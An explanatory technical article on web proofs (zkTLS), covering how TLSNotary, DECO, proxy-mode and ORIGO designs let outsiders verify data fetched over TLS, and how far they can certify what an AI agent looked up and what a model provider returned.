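# Proofs of where web data came from, and whether they can certify what an AI model saw or returned

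## Why a TLS session proves nothing to outsiders, and what a claim about a model requires

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind every web address that begins with https. It lets the client, the program that connects to a website, check which server it has reached, and it encrypts what the two send each other. Web browsers, banking apps and AI assistants that look things up online all rely on it. *Proxying Is Enough*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, points out that although the client obtains its data securely, TLS gives it no way to show anyone else that the data came from that server.

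A web proof is meant to give outsiders evidence that given parts of a transcript (the full record of the bytes sent and received in one TLS session) came from a session with a named server. Many engineers call the technique zkTLS, where "zk" stands for zero-knowledge. Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, consider "web proof" more accurate because some designs use no zero-knowledge proofs. The technique developed around blockchains, whose programs cannot open web connections themselves. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, apply it to AI agents, where the company that runs the system also keeps the record of what the system looked up and what the model answered.

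### How a TLS session works

A session has two stages. In the handshake, client and server agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. In the record stage they use those keys to exchange the actual web traffic. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current rules, a minor update that keeps the version number of the standard it replaces. Without the optional parts, a session runs like this:

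1. The client picks a secret number x and sends the server a "key share", X = g^x, together with some random data. Here g is a fixed public value, and the arithmetic is of a kind in which nobody can feasibly work back from X to x.

2. The server picks its own secret number y and replies with Y = g^y. The client computes Y^x and the server computes X^y, and both arrive at g^(xy). An eavesdropper who sees X and Y cannot compute that value. (In a toy version with g = 5 and arithmetic modulo 23, the secrets 6 and 15 give the key shares 8 and 19, and both sides end up with 2.)

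3. Both sides feed the shared value into the same formula, along with a hash, a short fingerprint, of the messages so far. They obtain identical keys and encrypt everything from here on, including the rest of the handshake.

4. The server sends its certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust for the purpose vouches that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. It then signs the handshake, both key shares included, with the matching private key. Anyone can copy the certificate, but only the holder of the private key can produce the signature.

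5. Each side sends a "Finished" message, a checksum that depends on the handshake keys. This confirms that both saw the same messages and hold the same secrets.

6. Both sides derive new keys for the web traffic, one for each direction. The client knows both of these keys, and so does the server.

The traffic then travels in records, chunks of at most 16,384 bytes. The sender protects each record with authenticated encryption, which hides the text and makes any alteration detectable. In the standard's notation, this is AEAD-Encrypt(write_key, nonce, additional_data, plaintext). The nonce is a value that must not repeat under one key, and TLS computes it from the record's position in the sequence. The additional data is the record's header. The receiver decrypts with the same key and gets either the original text or an error. Someone on the network who flips a single bit or swaps two records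 causes an error.

### Why the client can forge its own transcript

When a record from the server decrypts without an error, the client can conclude that the server made it, because only the two of them hold the key and the client did not make the record itself. An outsider cannot conclude this, because they cannot rule out that the client made it.

Suppose a bank's server sends its customer a record containing "balance: 120". The customer's software decrypts it, changes the text to "balance: 9120", and encrypts the result with the same key and sequence number. The new record passes every test the genuine one does. The customer could also invent all the records after the handshake. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) names this as the main obstacle to proving where web data came from, because the client holds valid authentication keys and can therefore authenticate anything. The bank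 example resembles one in Hacking Distributed's *Liberating web data using DECO, a privacy-preserving oracle protocol*, a plain-language account of the same work, which calls TLS useless for convincing a third party of a balance.

The server's signature covers the handshake but not the client's request or the server's answer, which come after it. *Janus* (Lauinger, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) writes out the TLS 1.3 handshake in 22 lines and marks which party computes each one. Both parties compute 14 of the lines, including every line that derives a key. Only one line, the signature on the handshake, uses the server's long-term private key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) likewise separates the certificate key, which establishes who the server is, from the short-lived secrets of each session.

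A forger can therefore put a genuine handshake, with a genuine signature, in front of invented records. The signature proves to an outsider only that the server once took part in a handshake with those key shares. If the client also reveals its secret number x, the outsider can recompute the keys and confirm that the records decrypt, but forged records decrypt too. TLSNotary, a project that develops web-proof software, compares a session that the client ran alone to a screenshot in its post *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless*, because people don't accept a screenshot as evidence when anyone can edit one.

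TLS is designed to protect two endpoints from everyone between them, so none of this is a flaw. The direct remedy would be for servers to sign their replies, since anyone can check a signature but only the key's owner can make it. Lauinger and colleagues grant that this is efficient, but it requires changes to the server's software. Zhang and colleagues add that each website could then decide which data its users may prove to others. Web proofs leave the server unchanged and add a witness to the session, who either holds part of the session key (joint-key mode) or relays and records the encrypted traffic (proxy mode). The witness must be present during the session, and the outsider must have reason to trust them. TLSNotary stresses that cryptography applied afterwards cannot make up for the lack of a witness.

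### Three cryptographic tools

A witness who could read the whole session would see private information. A request to an AI company, for instance, carries an API key, which acts as a password to the customer's account, and often instructions that the customer regards as a trade secret. Web-proof designs use three tools to let the witness check a session without reading all of it.

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose Ana predicts the winner of an election and wants to show later that she did not change her mind. She joins the name to a long random number, computes the hash, and gives it to a friend. The friend cannot read the name from the hash, and cannot find it by trying each candidate because the random number is secret. After the election, Ana reveals the name and the number, and the friend recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. Ana has no feasible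 way to find a different name and number that give the same hash. The committed data can still be false, so a commitment by itself is not evidence of where the data came from.

NIST, the US standards institute, describes a zero-knowledge proof as one that shows a mathematical statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a familiar illustration, a prover claims to a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and the prover has to say whether they were swapped. A prover who could not tell the balls apart would guess right half the time, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all of twenty rounds. After enough correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but has not learned which colour each ball is.

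For web data, the statement being proved is usually about a committed value. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to prove that she is over 18. She can commit to her date of birth and prove that the committed date is at least 18 years in the past without revealing it. This proof doesn't show whether the date came from a government record or Alice made it up.

Secure two-party computation lets two people who do not trust each other compute a function f(x, y), where x is one person's secret and y is the other's. Each learns only the result and what follows from it. Suppose two business partners want to know whether both would like to sell the firm. Each enters 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the function is logical AND. A partner who enters 0 gets 0 either way, and so learns nothing about the other's wishes.

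Kalka and Kirejczyk explain how a "garbled circuit" does this. For each input and for the output, the first partner picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four possible pairs of inputs, the first partner encrypts the correct output string under the two matching input strings, then shuffles the four results. The second partner receives the string for the first partner's answer and gets the string for their own answer through oblivious transfer, which hides from the sender which of two strings the receiver took. With one string per input, the second partner can decrypt exactly one of the four results. Larger functions, including the encryption that TLS uses, are built from many small circuits like this one. This simple version is safe only if both partners follow the rules, and protecting against one who cheats takes extra steps.

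### The parties, in an invented case

In an invented case, a shopper asks a company's AI assistant whether a space heater is safe. According to the company's log, the assistant fetched a recall notice from the site of a named product-safety agency. The notice covers several heaters and has the line "no recall" for this one. The assistant included that line in a request to a named model provider, then gave the shopper the model's reply, which said they could keep using the heater. Weeks later the heater catches fire, and an insurer wants to know whether the log is true.

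The company is the operator. It runs the AI system, makes the system's web requests and keeps the log. The agency's site is the source server. The model provider runs the model and returns its replies through an API, an interface to which other firms' software sends requests. The log describes two TLS sessions, one with the agency and one with the provider. The operator was the client in both and held their keys, so it is also the prover, the party that wants to show something about the sessions.

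A verifier takes part in a session as a witness and checks it as it happens. The insurer arrived weeks too late to do this. A notary is a verifier who witnesses sessions for people who were not there. One could have witnessed this session and issued an attestation, a signed statement about the session that the insurer could now check. Papers use different names for the witness. Kalka and Kirejczyk found "oracle", "verifier", "proxy" and "attestor", and they themselves use "verifier" for someone outside the connection.

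Grigor and colleagues treat the operator, which they call the host, as the main adversary. They assume the host cannot break standard cryptography but may swap one model for another, tamper with inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and publish only the results it likes. They cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise crypto tokens.

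### Five links in the log's claim

Grigor and colleagues define an agent's record, or execution trace, as a sequence of steps. Each step consists of the text the model produced and a set of triples (t, x, r), where t is the tool the agent called, x is the input it gave the tool and r is the result. In the heater case, one triple would hold the web-fetching tool, the address of the notice and its text. An operator can write a false trace in this form as easily as a true one.

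Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, observe that any step in an automated decision may deserve distrust. For example, the program may not have run on the inputs people think it did, or the output may not have come from that program. The claim in the heater case's log has five links and is true only if all five hold. Any one can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

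1. The source server sent these bytes. The operator may never have contacted the agency, or may have rewritten the notice with the session key. This link concerns origin alone, and a genuine notice can still be wrong.

2. The bytes entered the model's request unchanged. The notice arrived in one TLS session, and the request left in another, with a different server and unrelated keys. In between, the text sat unencrypted in the operator's own system. An operator could fetch a genuine notice that lists the heater as recalled and then type "no recall" into the request.

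3. The provider returned this reply to that request. Here the client's power to forge comes back in the second session. The operator could write the reply itself, or take a reply that the provider really gave and attach it to a different question.

4. The named model produced the reply. The provider's software computes the reply before TLS encrypts it, so the choice of model happens outside both sessions. Allen and colleagues remark that organisations not uncommonly claim to run one program while others suspect them of running a different one.

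5. The reply was the one used, and the log leaves out nothing relevant. The operator could send the same request ten times and log the most convenient answer, or show the shopper some other text altogether. It could also omit a second notice, fetched a minute later, that announced a recall. In that last case every entry in the log would be genuine.

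## Splitting the session key between client and witness

In the joint-key mode, the client and the witness each hold only a share of the session key, so neither can authenticate a record without the other. Researchers call this mode MPC-TLS, after multi-party computation.

### TLSNotary's first version

The idea came from people who wanted to buy bitcoins. Banks were hostile to the trade in 2013, and a buyer who paid a stranger by bank transfer had no good way to prove the payment. According to TLSNotary's own history, Dan Smidt proposed a remedy on the Bitcoin Talk forum that April. If the buyer could prove what the bank's website had displayed, buyer and seller could settle a dispute without a central exchange. Smidt developed the protocol with Adam Gibson and a developer who used the name oakpacific. They released an alpha version in June 2014 and a white paper in September, which presented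 a "mechanism for independently audited https sessions". At the time, the client was called the "auditee" and the witness the "auditor". The auditor took part in the session but never saw the full key or the full decrypted text.

The first TLSNotary depended on how TLS 1.0 and 1.1 turned the shared secret into session keys. They cut the secret in half, ran the hash function MD5 over one half and SHA-1 over the other, and combined the two outputs. Two people could therefore each hold one half and do their share of the hashing alone. TLS 1.2 runs a single function, normally SHA-256, over the entire secret, so someone with only half of it cannot start the computation. TLSNotary's first version therefore stopped working as websites moved to TLS 1.2.

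The DECO protocol of Zhang and colleagues, posted in 2019 and published in 2020, solved the problem for the newer versions. Its approach also interested Privacy and Scaling Explorations (PSE), a team at the Ethereum Foundation, which gave Smidt and a developer known as sinu a grant to revive TLSNotary by rebuilding it with modern tools.

### DECO's three-party handshake

DECO prevents forgery by keeping the complete authentication key from the prover until the prover has committed to the traffic.

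The prover and the verifier therefore act together as one TLS client. In TLS 1.2, where the server sends its key share first, the handshake goes like this:

1. The prover contacts the server as any client would. The server replies with its certificate and a signed key share, Y = g^y. The prover checks the certificate and the signature, then forwards them to the verifier, who checks them again.

2. The verifier picks a secret number v and gives the prover V = g^v. The prover picks a secret number p and sends the server the combined key share X = g^p · V, which equals g^(p+v).

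3. The server computes Z = X^y, as it would in any session. The prover computes Z_P = Y^p and the verifier computes Z_V = Y^v. The two results are shares of the server's value, because Z = Z_P · Z_V. Neither party can work out Z alone.

4. The prover and the verifier feed their shares into a secure two-party computation of the TLS key formula. Each comes out with a share of the authentication key k, such that k = k_P + k_V. Only the server knows k itself.

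The toy numbers from the ordinary handshake show why splitting the secret doesn't change what the server receives. In that example, the client's secret was 6 and its key share was 8. Suppose the prover now holds the secret 2 and the verifier holds 4. Modulo 23, their key shares are also 2 and 4, and the product is 8, so the server receives the same key share as before. The server's key share is still 19. The prover computes 19^2 = 16, the verifier computes 19^4 = 3, and 16 · 3 gives 2, the same shared value as before. Most real sessions use elliptic curves, where the combining operation is called addition, so Zhang and colleagues write Z = Z_P + Z_V.

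Only the prover connects to the server, and the connection looks ordinary to the server. However, TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the joint computation changes the timing of the messages, and someone might detect this by statistical analysis.

Step 4 is difficult because it mixes two kinds of arithmetic. The shares Z_P and Z_V are points on a curve, while the key formula takes one coordinate of the combined point and hashes it bit by bit. Zhang and colleagues estimate that combining the points inside a garbled circuit would take over 900,000 AND gates, not counting the most awkward operation, a modular inversion. DECO instead has the two parties convert their points into two ordinary numbers that add up to the coordinate. The circuit then only has to add them, which takes about 768 AND gates. The hashing that follows still needs many gates, and the whole optimised circuit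 for deriving the keys has 779,213 AND gates.

The conversion relies on turning a product of two secrets into a sum. Kalka and Kirejczyk describe a tool for this, oblivious linear evaluation. One party supplies two numbers, a and b, the other supplies x, and the second party learns ax + b and nothing else. Suppose the prover's secret is a = 3 and the verifier's is x = 5. The prover adds a random b = 11, and the verifier learns 26. If the prover keeps −11, the two now hold numbers that add up to 15, the product of their secrets, and neither has seen the other's secret. A party who cheats by entering a = 0 would know that the other party's result is b, so a secure version must test for zeros.

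### The request, the response and the released key

What happens next depends on the cipher that the server and client agreed on. DECO supports two families.

In the older one, CBC-HMAC, each direction of traffic has two keys. One encrypts, and the other produces a tag, a keyed checksum that shows the record came from someone who holds the key. DECO gives the prover the whole encryption key and splits only the tag key. To send a request, the prover and verifier compute its tag together without the verifier seeing the request. The prover then encrypts the request and the tag and sends them.

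Computing the tag jointly could be slow, since a full record takes up to 256 rounds of SHA-256. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this. HMAC, the tag formula, hashes twice and mixes in the key each time:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the message, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. SHA-256 processes its input in blocks, carrying a running state from each block to the next. The two parties jointly compute the state after the first inner block, which contains the key, and give it to the prover. The prover hashes the rest of the request alone, and the two compute the short outer hash together. The prover can't recover the key from the running state because nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards. The parties compute only a few blocks jointly, however long the request is. An older protocol description,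 TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, uses the same structure to move part of the key derivation out of the garbled circuit.

The server's encrypted response then arrives at the prover. The order of the next three actions is what makes the proof work:

1. The prover sends the verifier the encrypted request and response, together with its own key share k_P. This is the commitment.

2. The verifier releases k_V.

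3. The prover adds the shares to get k and checks the response's tag. It can then show the verifier the text, or prove statements about parts of it.

The bank customer cannot forge a record because they must commit to it before receiving k_V. To change "balance: 120" to "balance: 9120", the customer would need a valid tag for the altered record before committing, and cannot compute one without k_V. After the verifier releases k_V, the customer can compute any tag, but the verifier already has the original record.

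AES-GCM, the other family, uses a single key per direction for both encryption and authentication, so DECO must split the whole key. The prover and verifier jointly run the AES cipher over the entire request, and the amount of computation grows with the request's length. Unlike with CBC-HMAC, someone who knows a GCM key k can efficiently find a different key k′ under which the same encrypted record decrypts to a different text and still passes the integrity check. DECO therefore requires the prover to commit to its key share k_P as well as the encrypted record before learning k_V, and later to prove that the decryption key agrees with that commitment. Only one key is possible once both shares are fixed. AES-GCM matters more for the future because TLS 1.3 dropped CBC-HMAC.

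The verifier releases its share at the end, so the basic protocol suits sessions where the prover sends all its requests before it needs to read a reply. Fetching one page or sending one prompt to a model's API fits this pattern. Zhang and colleagues treat longer exchanges as an extension.

DECO's verifier checks the server's certificate during the handshake and so learns which site the prover visited. According to the project's FAQ, a TLSNotary notary sees only encrypted data and does not know the server's name. The notary does learn the time of the session, the lengths of the requests and responses, the number of round trips and the cipher. Whoever receives the proof checks the certificate afterwards, since the proof contains the domain name and the server's key share for that session. In the heater case, the notary could have witnessed the company's session without learning that it concerned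 product safety.

### What DECO guarantees, and on what premises

In the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues define, the verifier supplies a query template, Query, which the prover completes with a private value θ, such as an API key. The verifier also supplies a statement, Stmt, to evaluate on the reply, for example that a share price exceeds $1,000. If the verifier ends up with the result b for the server S, then the prover must have sent Query(θ) to S in a TLS session and received a reply R for which Stmt(R) = b, even if the prover departed from the protocol in arbitrary ways. A dishonest verifier cannot make the prover accept a false reply, and learns only the template, the server's name, the result and the lengths of the messages.

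For the heater log, notaries in the two sessions could have established that the agency sent the notice and that the model provider returned the reply, but not that the notice entered the model's request unchanged.

The security proof assumes that nobody can work back from a key share to the secret number behind it, and that the two-party computation and the zero-knowledge proofs are secure. It also treats the inner function of SHA-256 as if it were perfectly random. The proof covers only attackers who choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. A cheating party can still break off a session, but can't get a false result accepted.

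It also has a premise about the server. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest one, so that its reply counts as the truth.

The last assumption is that the prover and verifier do not collude. Together they hold the full key, so they can forge a record as easily as an ordinary client can alone. *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (Xie, 2025) lists the same two requirements for joint-key designs in general, namely trust in the server and no collusion between client and verifier.

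TLSNotary's FAQ makes the bolder claim that the protocol has no trust assumptions. This is fair for a verifier who takes part in the session, who doesn't have to rely on special hardware, a tamper-proof network or the prover's honesty. The insurer in the heater case is in a weaker position, since the same FAQ says that people who did not take part must trust the notary not to have sided with the prover. They must also trust the server as a source of data. Within those limits, the project's preference for the joint-key mode seems justified. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) calls it the "gold standard" of the project's two modes because no single party ever holds the full session keys.

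### Garble-then-prove and QuickSilver

DECO's original timings are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which steps took the most time. Zhang and colleagues ran the prover and the verifier on Amazon servers with eight virtual cores each, one in Ohio and one in Oregon. A round trip between them took 67 milliseconds. The TLS 1.2 handshake took 2.85 seconds, after 10.29 seconds of preparation that the two could do in advance. Computing an HMAC tag jointly took another 2.52 seconds. Encrypting a request with GCM took 1.2 seconds for 256 bytes and 9.1 seconds for two kilobytes. In their most demanding application, a bet on a share price, the protocol took 18.64 seconds, excluding preparation. The zero-knowledge proofs accounted for 12.97 seconds of that and needed up to 1.78 GB of memory.

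Later designs replaced both of the resource-intensive parts. The first was the form of two-party computation. Whoever builds a plain garbled circuit can cheat by building one for a different function. DECO used authenticated garbling, which protects against this while the session is running. Garble-then-prove, a design from 2024, uses a more efficient form, half-gates, which needs two encrypted entries per AND gate instead of the textbook four. The prover, who builds the circuit, can still cheat during the session, but the verifier will find out afterwards. Once the prover can no longer influence the session, the verifier can safely reveal all its key shares. The prover must then show in zero knowledge that the joint computation was done correctly. A prover who built a false circuit cannot do this, so the verifier rejects the session. Late detection is enough because a rejected session is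 of no use to the prover.

The second replacement was the proof system, which in DECO was a zkSNARK, a short proof that anyone can check quickly and at any time. DECO's proofs were under two kilobytes and took the verifier a few hundredths of a second to check, but they were slow to produce. Xie explains that zkSNARKs are badly suited to operations on single bits, which make up key derivation and AES, and that the prover often runs in a browser or on a phone. Garble-then-prove instead uses QuickSilver, an interactive system in which the prover and verifier exchange messages and the proof convinces only that verifier. This is a small drawback for joint-key designs because the verifier has to be online anyway. Xie reports that QuickSilver can prove a trillion AND gates for about $1.90 of computing on a machine with two virtual processors and 1 GB of memory.

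Xie, who works for the web-proof software company Primus Labs, says garble-then-prove is up to ten times faster than other joint-key designs. TLSNotary (2025) reports that its project also adopted QuickSilver, starting with release alpha.8, to replace older proofs that used garbled circuits, and that the change reduced both the data sent and the sensitivity to network delay.

### What a session costs in 2026

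TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks*, from May 2026, timed complete sessions with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. The tests used a 16-core desktop processor with 64 GB of memory and simulated three kinds of internet connection. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements*, from January, gives the speed and delay of each. The times are averages over ten runs. One byte of the transcript was hidden so that the software could not take the shortcut available when everything is public.

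| Connection | Bandwidth | Latency | Native program | In a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 20 Mbps | 20 ms | 14.5 s | 15.5 s |
| Mobile 5G | 30 Mbps | 30 ms | 10.4 s | 11.4 s |
| Fibre | 100 Mbps | 15 ms | 3.6 s | 4.8 s |

Most of this time is spent uploading. Before the TLS handshake begins, the prover sends the verifier about 30 MB of garbled-circuit material. This upload takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second, 12 seconds at 20 megabits per second, and one second at a gigabit per second. The processor matters much less. The January tests ran the previous release on a rented Amazon server, and their native times were within half a second of those in May.

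Distance also adds delay, because the handshake needs about 40 rounds of communication between prover and verifier. On a 100-megabit connection with a 200-millisecond round trip, typical of a satellite link, a session took 13.3 seconds.

Each kilobyte of the request adds far more upload than each kilobyte of the response. The TLSNotary FAQ gives a formula for the upload the project expected after an upgrade planned for 2025, which is about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte sent and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. A 1 KB request with a 100 KB response would need about 39 MB. In *TLSNotary Updates*, sinu (2023), the project's technical lead, explains that encrypting a single 16-byte AES block takes about 200 KB of garbled-circuit data. A kilobyte has 64 blocks and therefore needs roughly 13 MB, in line with the formula. The prover and verifier have to encrypt the request together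 before it can be sent, but the prover can wait until the session is over to decrypt the response alone and prove the result with QuickSilver.

This is awkward for calls to AI models, because prompts can be long. By the formula, a 20 KB prompt would need about 225 MB of upload. Even with short lookups, an operator whose system made a thousand a day would upload at least 30 GB a day to its witness. The operator could do the preparation in advance to shorten the wait, but would still have to send the data.

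Proving a response's contents can take even less work if none of them are private, as with a public recall notice. TLSNotary (2026) describes a "full-reveal" option in which the prover hands over the key for one direction of traffic, and the verifier decrypts the records itself. The prover doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof of that text, and the response's size hardly affects the work required.

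TLSNotary's May timings are for an earlier version of its software. In November 2026, the project announced Beta 1, with further performance improvements, as a step towards general release.

### Which TLS versions it works with

In May 2026 TLSNotary supported only TLS 1.2. The roadmap on PSE's *TLSNotary* page then listed full support for TLS 1.3 as paused.

TLS 1.3 needs a different joint handshake because it encrypts the server's certificate, and decrypting something that large inside a two-party computation would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues outline a way around this that relies on TLS 1.3 using separate keys for the handshake and the web traffic, but they built and timed the handshake only for TLS 1.2. *DiStefano*, a later joint-key design for TLS 1.3, comes with open-source code for BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chromium-based browsers. Its live phase took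 under a second and used at most 5 KB of data on a local network. Those figures exclude the preparation, so they cannot be compared with TLSNotary's totals.

The gap is tolerable for now because, according to the FAQ, almost every server still accepts TLS 1.2. If a source server or model provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, TLSNotary's joint-key mode could not witness sessions with it until its TLS 1.3 support was finished.

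## Letting the witness relay the encrypted traffic

In proxy mode, the prover holds the whole session key and runs an ordinary TLS session with the server, but every packet passes through the verifier, who forwards it and keeps a copy. The verifier has no key, so it cannot read the copy. After the session, the prover shows what some of the recorded bytes decrypt to.

The bank customer can still make a record with a false balance and a valid tag, but it won't fool the verifier, who received the genuine record from the bank before the customer did. The verifier therefore doesn't need to hold back part of the key, which it must do in joint-key mode.

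*ORIGO* (Ernstberger, Lauinger and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to an appendix of the DECO paper, where the verifier relayed the traffic but still took part in a joint handshake. In 2023 sinu called relaying a viable alternative but said TLSNotary had decided against it. Reclaim Protocol, a web-proof project, built its product on relaying, and TLSNotary added a proxy mode in 2026.

### TLSNotary's version

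The project's specification, TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, is for TLS 1.2. In that version, client and server first turn the shared value from the handshake into a "master secret" and then derive the session keys from it. A session goes like this:

1. Before connecting, the prover and verifier prepare the zero-knowledge proofs they will need. This takes far less data than preparing garbled circuits.

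2. The prover carries out the handshake through the verifier, sends its request and receives the response. The verifier records everything. TLS 1.2 sends the server's certificate and signature unencrypted, so the verifier can check them.

3. The prover proves the key derivation. It shows in zero knowledge that it knows a master secret from which the TLS formula yields a set of session keys and two checksums, one for each side's Finished message. The other inputs to the formula, such as the random data that both sides sent, are in the verifier's recording. The verifier learns the checksums but not the master secret or the keys.

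4. The two parties match the Finished messages. So far, the prover could have made up a master secret that has nothing to do with the session. The proof therefore also shows that the derived keys decrypt the two recorded Finished messages, and that these contain the same checksums. As TLSNotary explains, only someone who completed the key exchange could know a master secret that passes this test.

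5. The verifier checks the tags on the application data. The prover proves the value of the server's GHASH key, a number that AES-GCM derives from the session key and uses to compute tags. With it, the verifier recomputes the tag of every record the server sent and compares it with the recorded one. This ties the response to the same keys as the handshake.

As in joint-key mode, the prover can then reveal parts of the transcript or use the full-reveal option. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) states that the proof of key derivation still runs under the full-reveal option, so that the prover cannot hand over a false key.

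### When one ciphertext opens to two messages

The proof of key derivation guards against the kind of false key that DECO had to rule out for AES-GCM. Luo and colleagues asked whether the prover could skip this proof. In their design, the verifier only relays and records the encrypted traffic during the session. Afterwards, the prover hands over the response, the key and the nonce, and the verifier checks that they match the recorded ciphertext.

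The verifier cannot tell directly whether this key came from the handshake. The prover could show that it did by revealing its secret number from the key exchange, but the verifier could then also decrypt the request, including any password or API key in it.

Skipping the proof is safe if the cipher has key commitment, meaning that nobody can feasibly produce a ciphertext that decrypts without an error under two different keys. Almost all TLS traffic uses AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, and neither cipher has this property.

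Both ciphers generate a stream of random-looking bits from the key and nonce and combine it with the text. As a simplified example, suppose the sender encrypts a digit by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. The ciphertext 7 then decrypts to 3 if the secret digit is 4, and to 9 if it is 8. Any key decrypts any ciphertext to something, so only the tag can show that a key is wrong.

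The tag was designed to prevent forgery by outsiders who don't know the key. Both ciphers compute it with a fast algebraic formula, roughly a polynomial that has the ciphertext blocks as coefficients, evaluated at a secret point. Nobody can predict the result without knowing that point. A prover who picks both keys knows both points, and can solve an ordinary equation to find a ciphertext whose tag is valid under both keys. A tag made with a collision-resistant hash function would not have this weakness, but would take longer to compute.

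This can matter in proxy mode even though the server makes the ciphertext and Luo and colleagues assume the server is honest. The prover knows the session key as soon as the handshake ends and may be able to influence what the server sends next. Bank customers, for example, can change their own balance by moving money. With enough influence, a prover could get an honest server to send a ciphertext that also opens to a second message. This would break the assumption that the server's data does not depend on the session key. In Luo and colleagues' example, a customer whose true balance is 10 convinces the verifier that it is 1,000. Researchers had earlier exploited the lack of key commitment against Facebook Messenger.

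### The conditions under which relaying is enough

Luo and colleagues prove that their design is secure in general if the cipher has key commitment, and that it can fail without it. They then look for restrictions on the response that make the design secure with the ciphers TLS actually uses.

| Response | AES-GCM | ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Not secure | Not secure |
| Starts with a standard HTTPS header | Secure | Secure |
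| No such header, but the client cannot alter the data | Not secure | Secure |

The HTTPS result is the most useful in practice. A web server's reply begins with header lines, typically "HTTP/1.1 200 OK" and then the date and time. These two lines take up 54 bytes, and the prover has little control over them. There are 63 possible status codes, and 3,600 possible times if the verifier accepts any second within an hour, which makes 226,800 valid openings. Luo and colleagues call such a nearly predictable beginning "variable padding". A false key would have to turn the same encrypted bytes into another of the valid openings. Their limit on the prover's chance of success is, in simplified form:

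ε = (q²/2) · 2^(2v) · |S|² / 2^λ

Here q is the number of times the prover can run the cipher, so there are about q²/2 pairs of keys to try. The nonce is v = 96 bits long, so there are 2^192 pairs of nonces. |S| is the number of valid openings, and λ is the length of the opening in bits. Each combination works with a probability of about 1 in 2^λ.

Luo and colleagues get q²/2^221, using an opening of 56 bytes. With the 54 bytes they count elsewhere, the result is about q²/2^205. The difference hardly matters, because even with the second result, a prover who ran the cipher 2^80 times (about a trillion trillion) would have less than one chance in 30 trillion of succeeding.

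The result depends on how the server formats its replies. The HTTP standard requires a date from any server with a working clock, but only recommends putting it near the top. Apache and Nginx, two widely used server programs, put it there. The count also applies to the plain-text headers of HTTP/1.1, whereas HTTP/2 compresses its headers.

In a blog post about the proof by Luo and colleagues, Reclaim explains how it meets these conditions in production. It supports only HTTP/1.1 and accepts only replies that have status code 200 and are dated within the last ten minutes. Reclaim also proves what the request was, by having the prover reveal at least 41 characters that the verifier knows in advance, such as the web address. By the formula above, 41 fixed characters give a limit of q²/2^137, a much smaller margin than for the response. Reclaim concludes that its method is secure for practical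 use "beyond any doubt". This claim goes further than the proof, which assumes that the server is honest and that nobody has tampered with the connection to it.

The other positive result covers data that has no predictable header and that the client cannot change once the connection exists, such as a person's age or a share price. The cipher then needs only a weaker property, which Luo and colleagues call context unforgeability. It means that someone given a ciphertext and its key, nonce and message cannot feasibly find a different key and nonce that decrypt the ciphertext without an error. They compare the difference between the two properties to one in hash functions, where finding a second input that matches a given one is harder than finding any two inputs with the same hash.

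With ChaCha20-Poly1305, the chance of finding a second key and nonce is at most q/2^128, which is negligible. With AES-GCM it is at least about q/2^33, so a prover could expect to succeed after about nine billion runs of the cipher, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The danger is limited because the second message would normally be gibberish. Ernstberger and colleagues, who studied a closely related property, found it trivial to reach some second text, but estimated that reaching one of the prover's choosing would take around 2^128 attempts. They mention a technique that might reduce that number under certain conditions. Neither paper shows a prover turning a fixed share price into a believable false one.

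In the heater case, the recall notice would count as data that the client cannot alter, since the operator has no say in what the agency publishes. The model's reply would not count, because the operator writes the prompt and so strongly influences the answer. A verifier who skipped the proof of key derivation for the call to the model provider would have to rely on the HTTPS header.

### How much time the shortcut saves

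Luo and colleagues report a saving of 60 to 90% in running time. They calculated this from timings in earlier papers, by working out what share of the time went into steps that their result makes unnecessary, and did not time an implementation of their own. The saving is about 90% when everything private is in the request and the prover can reveal the response. It falls to about 60% when the prover also has to prove statements about a hidden response.

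*ORIGO*, one of the designs in this comparison, also has the verifier relay the traffic, but Ernstberger and colleagues consider plain relaying insecure and keep the proof. Their protocol is for TLS 1.3, which encrypts the server's certificate. The prover gives the verifier the secret that protects the server's handshake messages, so the verifier can decrypt and check the certificate without a zero-knowledge proof. This doesn't expose the web traffic, because TLS 1.3 uses separate keys for it. The prover then proves only the last part of the key derivation, from the handshake to the key for the server's data. Ernstberger and colleagues reduced this to seven runs of SHA-256's inner function.

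On a rented server with 16 virtual cores, ORIGO took about 1.5 seconds per session after the TLS exchange, and the prover and verifier exchanged only 2.4 KB. On a small server that Ernstberger and colleagues describe as weaker than a phone, ORIGO took 9.8 seconds. The client also needs a proving key of about 112 MB, which it can download in advance. In the timings that Luo and colleagues used, ORIGO's proofs took 1.69 seconds, including 1.08 seconds for the proof of key derivation.

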